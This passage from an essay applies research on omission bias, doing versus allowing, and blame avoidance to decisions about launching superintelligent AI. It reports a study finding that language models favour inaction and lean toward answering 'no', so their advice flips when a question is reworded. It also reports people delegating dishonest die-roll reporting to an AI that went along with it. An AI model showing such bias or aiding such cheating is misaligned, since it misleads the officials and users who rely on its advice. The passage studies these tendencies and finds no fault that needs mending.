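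Frances Kamm has two replies to the challenge from loss aversion. In her case of the snakes and the anti-venom, the driver may not run over one person to save five. Loss aversion cannot explain that judgment, because all six people stand to lose lives they now have. She also argues that the correct comparison does not depend on wording. We should compare an outcome with what would have happened if the person had not intervened, except where something else would have caused the same harm anyway.

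By Kamm's test, a government that blocks a safe and willing lab imposes a loss on patients, because they would have lived if it had not intervened. A company whose system kills people also imposes a loss, whereas a company that shelves its own system only withholds a gain. Rephrasing the question doesn't change these answers. But the philosopher Camilla Colombo objects that Kamm's reply works only if we already accept a particular account of doing and allowing. Foot, for instance, would say that the government merely allowed the patients to die.

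Colombo still regards the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a useful rule of thumb for finding people who are especially responsible for a harm. The rule is reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual or poorly described ones. She also argues that part of the distinction depends on what we expect of people, so there may sometimes be no fact about whether someone did harm or allowed it. Her defense supports our intuitions about superintelligence less than those about standard cases such as drownings, because superintelligence is unusual and nobody can yet describe it in much detail.

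### Letting someone else decide

People can also avoid blame by handing over a decision. In a laboratory game by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012), one player could divide money fairly or unfairly, or let a second player choose. The unfair division benefited both of them at the expense of two others, who might get a chance to punish them. If the second player chose the unfair division, that player received most of the punishment. Players also delegated much more often when they could be punished.

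A company could try the same thing by asking a regulator to approve a launch, or by letting an AI system decide when the launch was safe. Experiments suggest that delegating to machines can make people more willing to cheat. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. More than 80% cheated when they could delegate the reporting to an AI by telling it how far to favor profit over accuracy, which spared them from explicitly telling it to lie. These results don't show that other people would blame them less. A company that let an AI approve a launch would still be responsible for choosing to rely on the AI, even if there were a responsibility gap for what the AI did afterward.

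Officials might also ask a language model whether to permit a launch. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of 285 Americans and found that the models had a stronger omission bias and usually recommended doing nothing. In a second study with 474 people, most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Both tendencies probably came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and newer models may behave differently.

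A model with these tendencies would favor delay under some laws and launch under others. If companies needed a license to launch a system, an official might ask the model whether to grant one, and both tendencies would lead it to say no, which would delay the launch. If companies could launch unless the government stopped them, the official might ask whether to step in, and the model would again be inclined to say no, which would let the launch proceed. Officials could detect the problem by asking the model both whether to allow the launch and whether to block it.

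### Fear of blame, profit and rivalry

People may choose omissions because they expect less punishment for them. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) gave one player 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If time ran out, the first player got 85 cents and the second got nothing, which was worse for both than taking 90 cents. The share of first players who let time run out was 28% without punishment and 51% when a third person could fine them up to 30 cents. In a second experiment that also allowed an equal split, the share rose from 21% without punishment to 49% with it.

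The players were right to expect leniency. In the first experiment, the average fine was about 14 cents for letting the time run out and 21 cents for taking 90 cents, so those who did nothing ended up slightly richer. When players could get the same wasteful result only by actively choosing it, few did, and those who did were fined more than those who took 90 cents. The players who lost their money did not judge the omission significantly less wrong. If that is true outside the laboratory, bystanders may forgive a delay more readily than the patients who are dying because of it do.

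A participant in the brain damage experiment who preferred the riskier option of doing nothing explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred." Officials deciding about superintelligence could reason the same way, especially because the victims of a delay are harder to identify than the victims of a bad approval. They might let an application expire, as the players did, instead of openly rejecting it. Under a law that let companies launch unless officials stepped in, the same fear of being blamed for acting could make officials too slow to stop a dangerous system.

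Company executives have stronger reasons to act. If a launch succeeds, they and their shareholders may make a fortune, while other people would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. If they wait, a competitor may take their customers and decide how the technology develops. Political leaders may feel similar pressure from rival countries, and voters could blame them for falling behind. These incentives make a reckless launch more likely, though they do not excuse it.

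Fear of blame is also a poor protection against the worst outcome, in which a system kills everyone, because nobody would be left to blame the executives responsible. They have a stronger selfish reason to prevent an accident that kills a thousand people, since they would then face lawsuits, prosecutors and angry families.
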